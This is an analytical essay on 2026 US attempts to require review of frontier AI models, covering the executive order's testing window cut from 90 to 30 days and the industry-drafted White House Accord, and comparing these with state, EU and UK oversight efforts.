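Anthropic's Mythos led American officials to talk about compulsory review in the spring of 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report on 5 May that the White House was considering a formal role in vetting all new models before release. The White House had already briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not have the power to block them.

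The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the government was studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities could be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). By 8 May the government had apparently dropped the idea. Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft that would not require government approval. Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's remarks inside the administration (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026).

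If any draft ever required compulsory review, that requirement was therefore gone two weeks before the phone calls that made this order famous. The early briefings gave developers a chance to argue against it, but there is no mention in the reports that any did.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump said he didn't like parts of the order and feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

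Accounts conflict over who persuaded Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI all spoke with him between the evening before and that morning. Semafor said the three had persuaded the White House to stop. But The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reported that Musk denied this, writing that he had spoken to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

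Sacks's role is better supported, since several reports describe it and none of those denials came from him. He reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. One of Axios' sources gave another explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation", and Politico reported that too many chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

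Developers were divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the voluntary system. An industry source told Axios it was unclear why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws, and whether giving a model to the US government for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. The second objection would have mattered a great deal to UK AISI.

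Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as "nearly identical" to the May draft, which Gizmodo had published in full. The draft let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The signed order reduced this to up to 30 days, the only substantive change in the testing section.

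Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites one unnamed source who credits Sacks with obtaining the 30 days. The change is certain and the industry reportedly wanted it, but no named official has said that it was made for that reason.

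The same source said Sacks had secured a voluntary framework when others wanted a compulsory one. The May draft was already voluntary, so if the source is right, Sacks either secured this before that draft or kept the framework voluntary afterwards. The draft also contained the clause saying the section could not be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Axios says Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for that clause.

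Cutting the window by two-thirds may not have reduced the staff time available for each model. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. Suppose that companies had submitted all six at even intervals and that the government had kept each one for the full period. Reviewers would have had about six models in hand at any time under a 90-day window and about two under a 30-day window, so each model would have received the same staff time. But the shorter window rules out any test that takes more than a month, and it gives reviewers less time to catch up when several models arrive together.

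Other parts of the clause limit testing more. "Up to" sets a maximum and no minimum, so a developer could offer three days. The order also covers only models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count. The order would not cover a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order. The order's ban on interpreting it as a licensing power covered only the section on testing. It did not stop Lutnick from using export law ten days later to demand a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

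### The White House Accord

The companies reportedly wrote the next text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, themselves in September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and that they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then worked on a set of principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives. On 29 September Trump signed the accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

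Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, and have a board committee oversee both. Each also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The external auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not what its models can do. If a company designed weak controls, the auditor could truthfully report that they worked as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Each auditor reports to the company's own board, and the six companies will meet to write the standards.

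Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No law enforces the accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary.

Zuckerberg said the whole industry could agree to this as a start, and according to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Developers may also have hoped to make a stricter law look unnecessary. The timing is consistent with this, since the July attack on Hugging Face had prompted calls for regulation and the midterm elections were five weeks away. But none of the six has published a statement of that aim.

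In June the administration planned to have officials examine models, though developers could refuse. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that by September the administration had apparently moved in the other direction, towards what Trump called self-policing. The direction is less clear for outside checks, because six companies, including Meta, publicly accepted outside auditors, an idea that had twice been dropped from state bills in 2025.

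### The cases side by side

The seventh attempt has two rows, one for the June order and one for the accord. The salience column is a rough judgement, because no pollster asked the same question in all these places.

| Attempt | Outside check proposed | Capacity of the public body | What developers wanted | Salience | What survived | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yearly private audit from 2026 | A new division, dropped before passage | No new division, or a veto | High for a state bill | Nothing | Shown for the division, inferred for the veto |
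| SB 53, California | Yearly private audit from 2030 | No testing staff | Credit for EU or federal commitments | Moderate | Published self-assessments | Inferred |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yearly private audit | No testing staff, a new oversight office | No bill, or one that matched California's | Moderate | Published self-assessments, fast incident reports | Inferred |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yearly private audit from 2028 | No testing staff | Not established | Rising | The audit | None shown |
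| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation before release | Strong legal powers, limited testing staff | Nothing beyond the AI Act | Low | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Inferred for the exceptions |
| UK frontier AI bill | Binding access for UK AISI | Strong testing staff, no powers | Not public | Low | Voluntary testing only | Reported concern for US relations and investment |
| US order, June 2026 | Voluntary government access for up to 90 days | Skilled testers at the NSA and CAISI, no power to compel | A shorter window, no licensing | High | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Reported, partly denied |
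| White House Accord | Auditor or evaluator working with each company | No public tester involved | The text they signed | High | A voluntary promise | Reported authorship |

### Capacity, salience or both

The evaluators' capacity did not decide these outcomes. Britain has the most capacity of the seven but no testing requirement, while Illinois has some of the least and passed the only compulsory audit. Legal power explains the outcomes somewhat better, because the AI Act backed the EU code. Even if the chairs had written nothing, developers would still have had to evaluate their models and satisfy the Commission, so blocking the code would have gained them much less than blocking a bill.

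Public attention alone doesn't explain the outcomes any better. SB 1047 drew far more attention than SB 53, including from Hollywood actors and national politicians, but only SB 53 became law. The June order contained no duty to test, even though Mythos had frightened ministers and bankers by then. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to require testing. The EU's chairs kept their clause through ten months of technical drafting that few voters probably noticed.

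Attention also attracts opponents, which is part of the problem. Few companies write to a governor about a bill they expect to fail. By August 2024, people across the country were arguing about SB 1047, which gave its supporters a larger audience but also meant that Newsom's decision would disappoint more people.

The third possibility is that public attention puts testing on the agenda and capacity then shapes the text. This fits more of the cases. Alarm about ChatGPT helped bring about the EU's statute, and officials and experts filled in the details later. Alarm about Mythos led a reluctant president to consider testing. In California, Wiener could return with a second bill because the fight over his first had led Newsom to promise to keep working on the subject.

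A government's capacity to test models appears to influence who does the checking. The four state bills relied on private auditors or the developers' own reports because none of the states had officials who could test a model. The US and UK governments had their own testers, and their plans involved giving those testers access. The EU code falls between these approaches, with outside evaluators doing the work and the AI Office supervising.

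But the person with the final say seems to have mattered more than capacity in determining which checks became compulsory. Newsom, Hochul and Trump each received a text late in the process and could refuse it alone. Newsom vetoed his, Hochul had hers rewritten, and Trump postponed his and signed a weaker version. A developer or an ally who reaches such a person at the right moment can undo months of work, which is what Frazier and Rozenshtein mean by "policy by phone call". Brussels had no equivalent person to call, because 13 chairs wrote the code and the Act was already law.

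This pattern also has an exception, since SB 315 became law even though Illinois's governor could have vetoed it. The state's legislature normally finishes its regular session in May, so members probably voted before the Hugging Face attack but after the alarm over Mythos. Either the developers did not mind the audit or the governor was willing to ignore them, and each possibility would support a different explanation of how such clauses survive.

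The seven cases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than seven independent cases would. SB 53 exists because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and much of New York's final text comes from SB 53. OpenAI wanted California to recognise the EU's code. The British government was watching what Washington did. A single event, such as the 2024 American election, could have pushed several of the cases in the same direction even without lobbying.

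Attention to AI and evaluation capacity often rose together, so no case shows what a strong evaluation body would have achieved if AI had stayed obscure. The third explanation, that attention made a law possible and capacity shaped it, is also so vague that it can be made to fit almost any law.

The choice of cases also hides some of the industry's successes. In all seven, someone drafted a clause or at least promised one. Where developers persuaded a legislature not to begin, there is no draft to compare with a final text, and lobbying may work best in those cases.

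Several of these results could still change. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year later. If voters have lost interest in AI by then and Illinois's auditors are still questioning developers about their risk assessments, that would be better evidence for the strength of a legal duty than anything in the table.
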